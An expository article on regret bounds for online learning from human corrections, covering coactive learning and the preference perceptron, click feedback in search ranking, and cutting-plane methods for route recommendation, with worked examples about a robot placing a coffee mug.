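# Regret bounds for online learning from human corrections

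## Regret and corrections explained

Online learning is the study of machine learning systems that learn while they work. The system makes a decision, gets feedback and adjusts itself before the next decision, with no separate training period first. In learning from corrections, the feedback comes from a person who changes what the system did, such as a driver who ignores the suggested route or a householder who moves a robot's arm. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on the total amount by which the system's decisions fall short of the best ones available over the whole period of learning.

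Regret as a measure is older than machine learning. In the textbook *Online Learning*, Orabona (2019) traces it to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 compared the utility of an action with that of the best action in the same circumstances. In 1957 James Hannan extended the measure to games that the same players repeat many times, which is the form used today.

### A robot, a mug and a desk

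Suppose a robot brings a mug of coffee to somebody's desk every morning. Each morning is one round, and each round has four steps.

1. Context: the robot observes the desk, including the laptop, the person's hand and the free spots. Call this x_t, where t is the number of the round.
2. Action: the robot picks a spot y_t and puts the mug there.
3. Feedback: the person leaves the mug alone or moves it to another spot, ȳ_t.
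4. Update: the robot revises its estimate of what the person wants before the next morning.

In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) set out this protocol for search engines and film recommendations, and conjectured that it would also suit personal robots. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes similar work in robotics by Bajcsy and colleagues, which treats a person's pushes on a robot as evidence of a hidden reward and learns the reward's weights online.

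The person values each outcome by a utility U(x,y), which the robot never observes. Most of the theory assumes that this hidden utility is linear:

U(x,y) = w*·φ(x,y)

Here φ(x,y) is a list of features, the measured properties of the outcome, and w* is a list of weights that express how much the person cares about each feature. The dot means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. The theory also assumes that the feature list, taken as a vector, has length (norm) at most R. Robotics papers often use a hidden cost, which is the negative of the utility.

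Suppose the desk has three free spots for the mug. Each spot has two features, both between 0 and 1: reach (how close the mug would be to the person's hand) and clearance (how far it would be from the laptop). The person's weights are 1 for reach and 2 for clearance.

| Spot | Reach | Clearance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the laptop | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Front corner | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
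| Back corner | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

If the robot puts the mug beside the laptop, its regret for the round is 1.9 − 1.1 = 0.8, the value lost by not choosing the best spot. The person, who is on the phone, then pushes the mug to the back corner. This gains 0.6, three quarters of the 0.8 that the front corner would have gained. In the theory of α-informative feedback, α is the guaranteed minimum for this fraction.

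### Cumulative and average regret

Write y*_t for the best available action in round t. The cumulative regret after T rounds is the sum of the losses:

Reg_T = Σ_t [U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)], with t running from 1 to T

The average regret is Reg_T / T. A robot that never learned, and chose the spot beside the laptop every morning, would have a cumulative regret of 0.8T, so its average regret would stay at 0.8. If the robot learns, its cumulative regret grows more slowly than T and its average regret falls towards zero. In *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, Hazan (2019) treats this "sublinear" growth as the mark of a good algorithm.

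Many of the bounds have cumulative regret of order √T, meaning at most some constant times √T. Dividing by T gives an average regret of order √T / T = 1/√T. These are two ways of stating the same result, and papers use both. Shivaswamy and Joachims reported O(1/√T) average regret in their 2012 abstract, while *Coactive Learning*, their later journal article, refers to "square root regret". With the constant set to 1, the values are as follows.

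| Rounds T | Cumulative regret √T | Average regret 1/√T |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

A hundred times as many rounds gives ten times the total and a tenth of the average. These figures are in units of the person's utility, so an average of 0.01 is small on a desk where the worst spot costs 0.8 and would be large on one where it cost 0.02. The rate is also slow by human standards. At one mug a day, the step from 0.1 to 0.01 takes another 9,900 mornings, or 27 years. (A bound covers the worst case, of course, and the robot may do much better.)

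In some problems, regret can grow more slowly. In Orabona's opening example, an opponent picks a number between 0 and 1 each round, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared error. A player who always guesses the average of the past numbers has cumulative regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T, whatever numbers the opponent picks. This bound is about 22 after 100 rounds and 41 after 10,000.

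### What different kinds of feedback reveal

The lowest achievable regret depends heavily on what the learner finds out after each round. When the robot puts the mug beside the laptop, the person might respond in any of these ways, ordered from most to least informative.

| Feedback | What the person does | What the robot still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The full loss | States the utility of all three spots | Nothing about this morning |
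| The best action | Moves the mug to the front corner | How much better that spot is, and how the other two compare |
| A somewhat better action | Moves the mug to the back corner | The same, and whether a still better spot exists |
| A choice between two offered options | Picks the back corner when the robot proposes that or the laptop | Any hint about spots it did not propose |
| A score for the action taken | Rates the spot beside the laptop at 1.1 | Whether any other spot beats it |

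The settings at the two ends of the table have been studied the longest. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2005) contrasts a learner that sees the whole cost function after each round with one that sees only the cost of the point it chose, which is called the bandit setting. Corrections fall between these two settings. Shivaswamy and Joachims place their model there because each round gives information about two actions, the system's and the person's. The model most similar to theirs is the dueling bandit, in which the system picks both options and the person only chooses between them.

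The lower rows are not in a strict order. A score is an actual number, which no correction supplies, and a robot that gathered scores for many spots could work out the comparisons itself. But people find it hard to give such numbers consistently, as Shivaswamy and Joachims point out, whereas moving a mug is easy.

It is also easy to read too much into a correction. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections that 120 people had given to a robot, and took each one only as evidence that the person preferred the new movement to the planned one. The new movement may be an acceptable recovery from a bad position and nothing like the person's ideal. The absence of a correction is even harder to interpret. People decide for themselves when to step in, and Wang notes that their decisions do not always match the robot's success or failure. If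 a person leaves a mug where the robot put it, the mug may be in the best spot, or the person may not have been watching.

### What online gradient descent guarantees

*Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) introduced online gradient descent, the basic algorithm for a learner that sees the full loss. After each round, the algorithm moves its current point (here, the robot's list of weights) a small step in the direction that lowers the latest loss fastest. If the step leads outside the allowed set, it returns to the nearest point inside. Suppose every loss is convex (bowl-shaped), any two allowed points are at most D apart, and no loss has a slope steeper than L. Then, with a suitable step size, the cumulative regret is at most DL√T against every fixed point in the set, even if an opponent chooses the losses. Orabona shows that no algorithm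 can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

That step size depends on T, so the learner has to know the number of rounds in advance. Hazan gives a version with shrinking steps that doesn't require knowing T, but its bound is 3/2 times as large.

The mug robot cannot use the result directly, both because the utilities are missing and because its true loss is not convex. Let r be the robot's weight for clearance divided by its weight for reach. On the desk above, the robot chooses the spot beside the laptop if r is below 0.4, the front corner if r is between 0.4 and 3, and the back corner if r is above 3. Its true loss in these three ranges is 0.8, 0 and 0.2, so the loss is a step function, with no slope to follow on the flat parts. Algorithms for corrections instead reduce a surrogate loss, a convex function that they compute from the correction and use in place of the hidden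 true loss. Whether a small surrogate loss leads to a small true loss depends on how good the corrections are, so every guarantee of this kind needs an assumption about the person giving them.

### Fixed and moving standards

These bounds are on static regret, which compares the learner with one fixed standard chosen in hindsight. For the mug robot, that standard is the person's weights w*. The best spot may differ every morning because the laptop moves, but the importance of reach and clearance stays the same.

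People change, though. Somebody who has once spilled coffee on a keyboard will care more about clearance afterwards. Dynamic regret allows for this by comparing the learner with a sequence of standards u_1, …, u_T, one for each round. If w_t is the learner's point in round t and ℓ_t is the loss, it is

Σ_t ℓ_t(w_t) − Σ_t ℓ_t(u_t)

Static regret is the special case in which all the u_t are equal. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) notes that a sublinear bound on dynamic regret is impossible in general, since the standard might change greatly every round. The bounds therefore include the path length P, the total distance the standard moves.

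With the same step size as before, Orabona's regret bound for online gradient descent is (D + P)L√T. Take D = L = 1 and T = 10,000. If the person never changes, the bound is 100. One change of mind of size 1, the largest that the set allows, doubles it to 200. With 99 such changes, the bound is 10,000, an average of 1 per round, which guarantees nothing because regret in a single round cannot exceed 1. If P were known beforehand, the learner could take larger steps and lower this bound to about 1,400. Nobody knows in advance how often a person will change, but Orabona describes a method, ADER, that comes close to 1,400 without needing P.

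For systems with many users, *PEARL* (2026) splits its regret bound between users whose tastes have shifted and users whose tastes are stable. For users whose tastes have shifted, the analysis includes a delay before the system detects the shift. The delay depends on how heavily the system smooths its record of recent errors, and is about seven interactions with a smoothing factor of 0.9. Stable users add almost no regret if the system already models them well. However, the bound for a stable user includes twice the remaining error times the number of interactions, so if the error never goes away, the bound allows regret to grow in proportion to time.

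### What a regret bound leaves open

A bound on a sum only loosely limits each term. For example, a robot might put the mug in the right place every morning except mornings 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers, when it makes a mistake with a loss of 1. It will have made 10 mistakes by morning 100 and 100 by morning 10,000. Its cumulative regret after T mornings never exceeds √T, even though it never stops making mistakes. Another robot might lose 0.01 every morning and reach the same total after 10,000 mornings.

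Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) make this objection in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, using medicine as their example. A drug policy that causes a few severe complications can have the same regret as one that causes many minor side effects, and an algorithm with an optimal regret bound may still give the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients. They propose a stronger guarantee, uniform-PAC, which with high probability limits the number of rounds with an error above ε, for every ε at once. This rules out the robot that errs on square-numbered mornings, though *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that it still permits a very bad choice at some late but finite round. *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) adds that a constant probability of catastrophic failure remains.

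Low regret does not ensure safety during learning, and can even work against it. Dann and colleagues consider a learner that chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the result of its own choice. To keep its expected regret sublinear on every problem of this type, the learner must keep trying both options forever, even if one is dangerous. Corrections help because the person searches for better options, so the algorithm doesn't have to. The algorithm of Shivaswamy and Joachims always presents the option it currently rates highest and never experiments on purpose. But it starts with all its weights at zero, so its first choices are arbitrary, and it may well put the first mug on the keyboard.

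A robot can have low regret without having found the person's true weights. Doubling every weight changes no choice, so choices alone cannot reveal the scale of the weights. The ratio between the weights can also stay wrong. On the desk above, any r between 0.4 and 3 leads to the front corner, so a robot that gives reach and clearance equal weight has zero regret there, although the person cares twice as much about clearance. *Another short proof of OCO and miscellanea*, a post on the blog Longest path search, notes that in online gradient descent, without further assumptions, the last point reached and even the average of all the points can be far from the best one while the regret is low. Real people's true weights cannot be observed, so Wang tested the learned values on two substitute tasks, inferring a person's goal and predicting when the person would step in.

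The robot's wrong ratio of weights does no harm until the desk changes. Suppose the person moves to an office with two free spots, one with reach 0.9 and clearance 0.3, the other with reach 0.4 and clearance 0.7. The spots' utilities to the person are 1.5 and 1.8. The robot weights reach and clearance equally, so it scores the spots at 1.2 and 1.1 and picks the first. After years without a mistake, it incurs a regret of 0.3 on its first morning in the new office.

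## Search rankings that users improve by clicking

A search engine has to sort a new set of documents for every query, so it cannot memorise the right order for each one. It has to learn weights that carry over from one query to the next, and it has to learn them from its users. They will never write out an ideal ranking, but they do click, and a user who skips three results and opens the fourth has hinted that the fourth should have ranked higher.

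Shivaswamy and Joachims built their 2012 theory of coactive learning around such hints. The system and the user share a goal, the outcome with the highest utility, but neither can find it alone. The search engine can compare a huge number of rankings but has no direct access to what the user values. The user can recognise a better ranking but cannot search through all the possible ones or state the weights w*. The rounds run as in the mug example, with x_t as the query, y_t as the engine's ranking and ȳ_t as the improved ranking that the user's behaviour implies.

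Suppose the engine lists documents A, B, C and D, and the user clicks on B and D. The engine can infer that this user would have preferred the order B, D, A, C. That order is probably an improvement, but it may not be the best, since the user may have missed an excellent document further down. Shivaswamy and Joachims model the user as somebody who picks the best option from a limited set, such as the results they looked at. The same model fits a person who turns down a recommended film and rents another after browsing.

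### How good a correction has to be

A correction could be better than the system's choice by a hair and teach the system almost nothing. The theory therefore measures a correction against the best one possible. Feedback is strictly α-informative if, in every round,

U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ≥ α [U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)]

where α is a number above 0 and at most 1. The left side is the user's improvement. The bracket on the right is the system's regret for the round, which is also the largest improvement that anybody could have made. The push that moved the mug from the laptop to the back corner satisfies the condition for any α up to 0.75. (Whether a correction that is merely better, by any amount, can suffice is a question that later work on robot arms takes up.)

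Real users will sometimes break this condition. Shivaswamy and Joachims allow for that with a slack term ξ_t, which records how far a correction falls short:

U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) = α [U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)] − ξ_t

This is the version in their 2015 article, which allows slack to be negative. The 2012 paper did not, which matters when good and bad corrections alternate. For example, suppose α is 0.5. One morning the person moves the mug from the laptop to the back corner, gaining 0.6 where the condition required 0.4, so the slack is −0.2. Another morning the robot chooses the back corner and the person absent-mindedly moves the mug next to the laptop, losing 0.6 where the condition required a gain of 0.1, so the slack is 0.7. The total is 0.7 under the 2012 definition but 0.5 under the 2015 definition, because the good correction offsets part of the bad one.

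With enough slack, the equation holds for any user, even one who clicks at random. It becomes an assumption about users only when combined with a claim that the slack is small.

The weakest of the three conditions is expected α-informative feedback. It has the same form, but the left side is an average over the user's possible responses to the system's current choice:

E_t[U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t)] = α [U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)] − ξ̄_t

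Here ξ̄_t is the slack that remains after averaging. Suppose the robot has put the mug in the back corner, where the best correction would gain 0.2. Nine times out of ten the person makes that correction by moving the mug to the front corner, and one time in ten they put it beside the laptop and lose 0.6. The average gain is 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12, so the feedback meets the condition with α = 0.6 and no slack, even though some corrections do harm. If the person slips one time in four, the average gain is zero and no positive α satisfies the condition without slack. The tolerance for slips is this low because the robot's choice was already nearly right, so a bad correction can lose much more than a good one gains.

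### The preference perceptron

The preference perceptron, the basic algorithm for coactive learning, has one setup line and four lines that repeat every round.

1. Set all the weights to zero: w_1 = 0.
2. Observe the query x_t.
3. Present the ranking y_t with the highest score w_t·φ(x_t, y).
4. Obtain the user's improved ranking ȳ_t.
5. Add the features of the improved ranking to the weights and subtract those of the presented one: w_{t+1} = w_t + φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t).

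These lines use neither α nor the slack, which appear only in the analysis, so the system needs no information about how good its user's corrections are.

In the third line, the engine has to find the highest-scoring ranking, and even ten documents have more than 3.6 million possible orders. For their search experiments, Shivaswamy and Joachims chose features that let the engine find this ranking by scoring each document separately and sorting the list. They computed a ranking's features by adding together the features of its top five documents, each divided by log(i + 1), where i is the document's position, so documents nearer the top count for more.

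The mug robot example has only three spots, so a reader can follow the algorithm by hand. The weights below are for reach and clearance, in that order. On the first morning all three spots score zero, and the robot happens to pick the one beside the laptop.

| Morning | Weights | Robot's choice | Person's correction | Change in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | Beside the laptop | Back corner | (−0.8, +0.7) |
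| 2 | (−0.8, 0.7) | Back corner | Front corner | (+0.6, −0.2) |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.5) | Back corner | Front corner | (+0.6, −0.2) |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.3) | Front corner | None | (0, 0) |

The first correction makes the robot overshoot. The person pushed the mug out of reach to get it away from the laptop, so the robot's new weights penalize reach. Two more corrections undo this. From the fourth morning on, the robot chooses the best spot, so the person has nothing to correct and the weights stop changing. The total regret is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2. The final weights still have the wrong ratio, but this does no harm on this desk.

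The preference perceptron is named after the perceptron, an early method for learning to classify. Their updates look alike, but the original perceptron needs the correct answer after every mistake, while the preference perceptron needs only an answer better than its own. Its update is also a step of online gradient descent, with step size 1, on a surrogate loss equal to the score of the system's ranking minus the score of the user's. Shivaswamy and Joachims trace why this works to a 1973 result of Polyak and Tsypkin, which shows that a descent method doesn't need the true gradient as long as the direction it follows agrees with the gradient on average.

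### Why the regret stays small

The main theorem states that, for any α between 0 and 1 and any hidden weights w*, the average regret of the preference perceptron satisfies

Reg_T / T ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ_t ξ_t

where ‖w*‖ is the length of the vector of hidden weights. The proof is short. It tracks two quantities, the length of the learned weights and their product with w*, and shows that one limits the other. Write Δ_t for the change in the weights in round t, φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t).

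The length comes first. Squaring it after an update gives

‖w_{t+1}‖² = ‖w_t‖² + 2 w_t·Δ_t + ‖Δ_t‖²

The middle term is never positive, because the system chose y_t as an option with the highest score under w_t, so the user's ȳ_t cannot score higher. The last term is at most 4R², because Δ_t is the difference between two vectors of length at most R. The squared length starts at zero and grows by at most 4R² each round, so after T rounds it is at most 4R²T, and the length is at most 2R√T.

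The product with w* is simpler. The learned weights are the sum of all the changes, and multiplying a change by w* gives the difference in utility between the user's option and the system's. Hence

w_{T+1}·w* = Σ_t [U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t)]

which is the sum of all the improvements that the user made.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality joins the two results. It states that the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

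Σ_t [U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t)] ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖w_{T+1}‖ ≤ 2R‖w*‖√T

The room for improvement has to shrink, because if the user could keep making improvements of the same size forever, the left side would grow in proportion to T and overtake the right side, which grows only with √T.

The mug robot's figures after three corrections provide a check. Its weights (0.4, 0.3) have length 0.5, and their dot product with the person's weights w* = (1, 2) is 1.0. The person's three improvements were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which also add up to 1.0. The length of w* is about 2.24, so the Cauchy-Schwarz limit on the dot product is 0.5 × 2.24 = 1.12.

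The bound of 2R‖w*‖√T on the sum of improvements does not depend on the quality of the user's feedback. It holds even for a user who reorders results at random, but for such a user it does not limit the regret, because a small total improvement does not mean that little improvement was possible. Under the α-informative condition, the sum of improvements equals α times the cumulative regret minus the total slack. Combining this with the bound and dividing by αT gives the theorem.

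The queries need not follow any pattern either. They can differ in every round, and there can be infinitely many of them. Guarantees that assume random, independent queries would be hard to apply to a search engine, because what people look for changes with the news and the season.

With expected α-informative feedback, the same bound holds for the expected regret, with ξ̄_t in place of ξ_t. The proof averages over the user's responses at each step, and its last step uses Jensen's inequality (here, that the average length is at most the square root of the average squared length). This guarantee is weaker because it covers only the average over the user's possible responses, so the regret in a single run can exceed the bound.

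### How many rounds the bound needs

Every utility lies between −R‖w*‖ and R‖w*‖, so the regret in one round is at most 2R‖w*‖. Without slack, the bound on the average regret is this maximum divided by α√T, so it is informative only when T is larger than 1/α². The bound falls to a fraction ε of the maximum after 1/(α²ε²) rounds.

| α | Rounds before the bound is informative | Rounds to 10% of the maximum | Rounds to 1% of the maximum |
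|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

A busy search engine can process a million queries, far more than the number of trips a robot could make if it carried one mug a day.

The theoretical maximum can also be far above any regret that occurs in practice. On the mug desk, 2R‖w*‖ is about 4.1, while the worst available choice has a regret of only 0.8. With α = 0.75, the bound on the average regret doesn't fall below 0.8 until morning 48, although the robot in the table made its last mistake on morning 3.

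Slack is harder to overcome than a low α. If the slack is ξ in every round, the second term of the bound is ξ/α for any T, so more data cannot bring the guarantee below that floor. A slack of 0.05 gives a floor of 0.1 when α is 0.5, and 0.5 when α is 0.1. Only the average slack matters, though. If a user gives poor corrections for the first hundred rounds and good ones afterwards, the total slack stops growing while T keeps growing, so there is no floor.

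Slack can arise even when the user's corrections are sensible. The theorem assumes that utility is linear in the features. If the user cares about something the features don't measure, a sensible correction can look bad under every set of weights, and the mismatch enters the bound as slack.

### A lower bound and some faster rates

No algorithm for coactive learning can improve on the 1/√T rate in general, even if every correction is perfect. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this with a problem that has T rounds and T features. In round t only feature t is present, and the system has to choose between +1 and −1, which amounts to guessing whether the user likes that feature. The hidden weight of each feature has size 1/√T, and its sign is always the opposite of what the system chose. The user then points to the other option, which is the best one, so α = 1 and there is no slack. But the learner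 can never use this correction, because it only gives information about feature t, which doesn't appear again.

The system's regret is 2/√T in every round, so its average regret is also 2/√T. In this problem R and ‖w*‖ both equal 1, so the theorem's upper bound is 2/√T too, matching the average regret even in the constant.

The construction needs as many features as rounds, so keeping a learner uncertain for 10,000 rounds would take 10,000 features. A system with a fixed set of features reuses the same ones, and research on route recommendation has exploited this to get better rates when the dimension is fixed.

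Changing the definition of loss can also give a faster rate. The loss in their 2015 article can be a convex function of the utility gap, such as its square, so that one bad ranking can weigh more than several mediocre ones. For general convex losses, a variant of the perceptron with shrinking steps keeps the 1/√T rate. If the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, a second-order algorithm achieves log(T)/T. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.0009 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.01 for 1/√T.

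The faster algorithm's bound grows in proportion to the number of features, and part of each update takes time proportional to the cube of that number. In both of these theorems, only positive slack counts, so good corrections can no longer make up for bad ones. Plain regret is linear in the utility gap, so it is not strongly convex and the theorem gives no faster guarantee for it. In simulations without noise, however, it also grew only logarithmically.

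One variant updates only once every k rounds, since a search engine with heavy traffic may be unable to update after every query. This multiplies the main term of the regret bound by √k, or about 7 for k = 50, although the delay did much less damage than that in simulations. Another variant multiplies the weights instead of adding to them. Its bound depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, which can be an advantage when few features matter to the user.

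### Testing the assumption on clicks

All of this depends on users' clicks pointing to better rankings. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this on records from an earlier experiment, in which 16 undergraduates each answered the same ten questions using Google. For half the questions, the students had to find a piece of information, and for the other half, a particular website. On average, a student typed 2.2 queries and clicked on 1.8 results per question.

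To turn the clicks into a correction, the researchers took the ranking from the student's first query and moved to the top everything the student had clicked on while working on that question. They then compared the two rankings using discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of search quality. It adds up the relevance of the top ten results, after dividing each result's relevance by the logarithm of one plus its position. Five other students judged the documents' relevance by hand.

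The corrected ranking was better in about 60% of cases, worse in about 10%, and equally good in the remaining 30%. The ties were mostly cases where the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A learner can recognise and skip those cases. When clicks changed the ranking, they improved it in roughly four in five cases and made it worse in roughly one in seven.

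The experiment also tested whether clicks remain reliable when the search engine is bad. About a third of the students unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order, and another third received them with the first two swapped. The corrections were accurate in all three groups. Shivaswamy and Joachims suggest that this is because a poor ranking is easier to improve on, even though it makes good results harder to find. Similarly, the α-informative condition requires an improvement that is a fraction of what is available.

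This is good evidence that clicks usually indicate a better ranking, though it comes from a small group of students. It is weaker evidence about regret, because the comparison shows how often a correction helped, while the bound depends on how much it helped relative to the best possible ranking. The judges may also have had a different idea of relevance from the student who was searching. Most importantly, no system was learning from these clicks, so the study could not show what happens after many corrections, when the ranking has little room left to improve.

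### Simulated users with noisy judgement

Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated users to study learning over many rounds. For web search, they used a public collection from Yahoo! in which each document has a relevance rating from 0 to 4 for a given query. They set the hidden weights w* to those that best fitted all the ratings.

The first type of simulated user knew w* and always gave strictly α-informative corrections. With these users, average regret fell substantially within tens or hundreds of rounds and kept falling towards zero. The quality of the corrections affected regret less than the bound suggests. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the bound by ten, but the measured difference was much smaller, partly because the simulated users often gave better corrections than α required.

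A second type of user read the first 10 or 25 results and moved the five with the highest ratings to the top. No set of weights fits the ratings perfectly, so these users' corrections were sometimes wrong by the standard of w*. This time the regret levelled off above zero, as expected from the slack term in the bound. Regret was slightly higher with users who read 25 results than with those who read 10. The ratings contain errors, and the five highest ratings in a longer list are more likely to be too high.

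The researchers repeated the tests on film recommendations, using MovieLens, a collection of a million ratings by 6,040 people. They worked out the films' features from half the people's ratings and treated the other half of the people as users. Regret was again higher when these users judged films by ratings rounded to whole numbers instead of by their exact utilities.

They also compared the preference perceptron with a dueling bandit algorithm, which tries a random change to its weights and keeps it if the user prefers the result. On web search, the perceptron needed fewer than 100 rounds to do as well as the dueling bandit did after about 28,000. This held for both types of user, even though the researchers had given the dueling bandit the best of 25 parameter settings, chosen in hindsight. A correction points the perceptron in a useful direction, which the dueling bandit has to find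 by chance. With noisy feedback, the perceptron also did better over most of the range than a ranking support vector machine, a standard method that had to be retrained repeatedly as data came in. The perceptron's runs on the search data took about 20 minutes, compared with about 20 hours for the support vector machine.

These users read every result down to a fixed depth and gave each the same attention, so they were more thorough than real people, who look mostly at the top of the page.

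### Why biased clicks unsettle the learner

Clicks are both noisy and biased, according to *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (2006). They are noisy because people who type the same query may want different things, and biased because they depend on a result's position as well as its relevance.

Raman, Joachims, Shivaswamy and Schnabel found in *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013) that existing coactive learning algorithms can be unstable and ineffective in real settings with significant bias and noise. Two of the four had introduced those algorithms the year before.

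The expected α-informative condition helps to explain how this can happen. Suppose the engine has reached the ideal ranking for a query. The gap to the best ranking is now zero, so the condition requires only that corrections do no harm on average. But a stray click on a lower result will usually make the ranking worse, and no correction can improve it to offset the harm. Users who are satisfied with the order leave it unchanged and cause no update. After a stray click, the preference perceptron moves its weights away from the ones that worked, and the steps do not get smaller with time. After enough stray clicks the ranking deteriorates, useful corrections become possible again, and the weights drift back.

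Position bias can also prevent useful corrections. If people rarely look at the ninth result, an excellent document there gets few clicks, and the engine receives no correction even though a large one is available. The bound counts both harmful and missing corrections as slack, and persistent slack keeps the guaranteed regret from falling to zero.

### Learning from slightly shuffled results

*Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* proposes showing users a slightly altered version of the engine's ranking. The 2006 paper on clickthrough logs had already used a small alteration to collect unbiased data. Its method, FairPairs, randomly flips the order of neighbouring results.

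An example with made-up numbers shows why flipping helps. Results A and B are neighbours, and A is better. The engine learns only when a user clicks on just the lower result, since any other response gives no reason to change the order. 10% of users click only on B when A is on top, and 30% click only on A when B is on top.

| Order shown to 100 users | Clicks in favour of B over A | Clicks in favour of A over B |
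|---|---|---|
| A always on top | 10 | 0 |
| Each on top for 50 users | 5 | 15 |

With a fixed order, everything the engine learns about this pair is wrong, even though its users prefer A and their clicks reflect that. The users who would have clicked on A in the lower position never see it there. With random flips, both results appear in the lower position equally often, so position no longer favours either and the clicks favour A by three to one.

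The 2006 paper proves that position does not affect the preferences FairPairs collects, given two assumptions about how people click, which the paper checks on a real search engine. It also proves that learning from such data eventually leads to an ideal ranking, if one exists. When users want different things from the same query, there may be no ranking that is ideal for all of them.

Raman and colleagues prove bounds on the average regret of their perturbed algorithm, so the guarantee no longer depends on clicks being free of bias and noise. They tested the algorithm on benchmarks and in a user study on a live search engine, and report that it substantially outperformed existing methods. The live study is important evidence because the corrections came from people who were looking for something. However, it only compares one algorithm with another, and because nobody can observe the users'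 true utilities, it cannot establish how close the better algorithm came to the ideal ranking.

The original algorithm always presented the ranking it scored highest, and perturbation gives up this advantage. Even after the engine has found the right order, it shows some users a slightly worse one in order to keep learning. The loss in quality depends on where the swap occurs. Swapping the first two results lowers discounted cumulative gain about 31 times as much as swapping the ninth and tenth, if the difference in relevance is the same.

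## Routes that drivers choose over the suggested one

When a driver ignores a navigation service's suggestion and takes another road, the service sees one complete alternative route, which may well be the best available. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues took this example from services such as Google Maps and named the problem contextual recommendation in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (2021). Each route has features such as travel time, traffic, distance and number of turns, and the service has to learn how the driver weighs them. The basic model assumes that the driver always takes the best available route, which is the α-informative condition with α = 1 and no slack.

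The order-√T lower bound for search rankings relied on a new feature in every round. A navigation service uses the same few features on every trip, so what it learns from one refused suggestion helps it make the next one. If the number of features, d, is fixed, the total regret can stay below a constant no matter how many trips follow.

The learner also benefits from seeing the driver's choice rather than a score. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* that a learner that sees only noisy scores for its own suggestions cannot in general avoid regret of order d√T. Such a learner has to average many scores to cancel the noise. If the driver took the best route, a single refusal rules out all the weights under which the suggested route would have been better than the driver's.

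### A driver who weighs time against tolls

Suppose a driver cares only about time and tolls. If utility is measured in dollars, the only unknown is v, the amount she would pay to save a minute. The service starts with an interval from $0 to $1 that contains v, and it uses the midpoint of the interval as its guess for v. Every trip offers a free road and a faster toll road, and the toll road is the better choice if its price per minute saved is below v. In the table, the driver's true v is $0.30.

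| Trip | Toll road saves | Price per minute | Guess | Suggested | Taken | Regret | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 min for $8 | $0.40 | $0.50 | Toll | Free | $2.00 | 0 to 0.40 |
| 2 | 12 min for $3 | $0.25 | $0.20 | Free | Toll | $0.60 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| 3 | 25 min for $8 | $0.32 | $0.325 | Toll | Free | $0.50 | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| 4 | 30 min for $6 | $0.20 | $0.285 | Toll | Toll | 0 | 0.25 to 0.32 |

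A refusal means the price per minute lies between the service's guess and the driver's v, so the service can move one end of the interval to that price. Since the guess was the midpoint, this removes at least half of the interval.

The regret of a refused suggestion is the number of minutes saved times the distance between v and the price per minute. That distance is at most half the interval. If no toll road saves more than 30 minutes, the first refusal costs at most $15, the second at most $7.50, the third at most $3.75, and so on. The sum never exceeds $30, however long the driver uses the service. After the four trips above, the interval is 0.07 wide, so all future refusals together can cost at most 30 × 0.07 = $2.10. The same bounds hold with more routes to choose from, because the argument involves only the suggested route and the one taken.

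A constant bound also limits the total number of serious mistakes, while a bound of order √T lets that number grow with T. If each serious mistake costs at least 50 cents, a total of $30 allows at most 60 of them.

### Cutting planes

With several unknown weights, the interval becomes a region in d dimensions, which Gollapudi and colleagues call the knowledge set. It contains all the weights that fit the driver's choices so far. The service picks a point p_t in this region and suggests the route that would be best if p_t were the driver's true weights. Suppose the driver takes another route, and let Δ_t be the features of her route minus those of the suggested one, as in the preference perceptron. Under p_t the suggested route scores at least as high, and under w* the driver's route does. Hence

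p_t·Δ_t ≤ 0 ≤ w*·Δ_t

This inequality places w* on one side of a plane that passes through p_t at right angles to Δ_t, so the service can discard everything on the other side. Algorithms that search this way are called cutting-plane methods. The inequality also limits the regret for the trip, w*·Δ_t, to (w* − p_t)·Δ_t, which can be large only if the region is wide in the direction of Δ_t.

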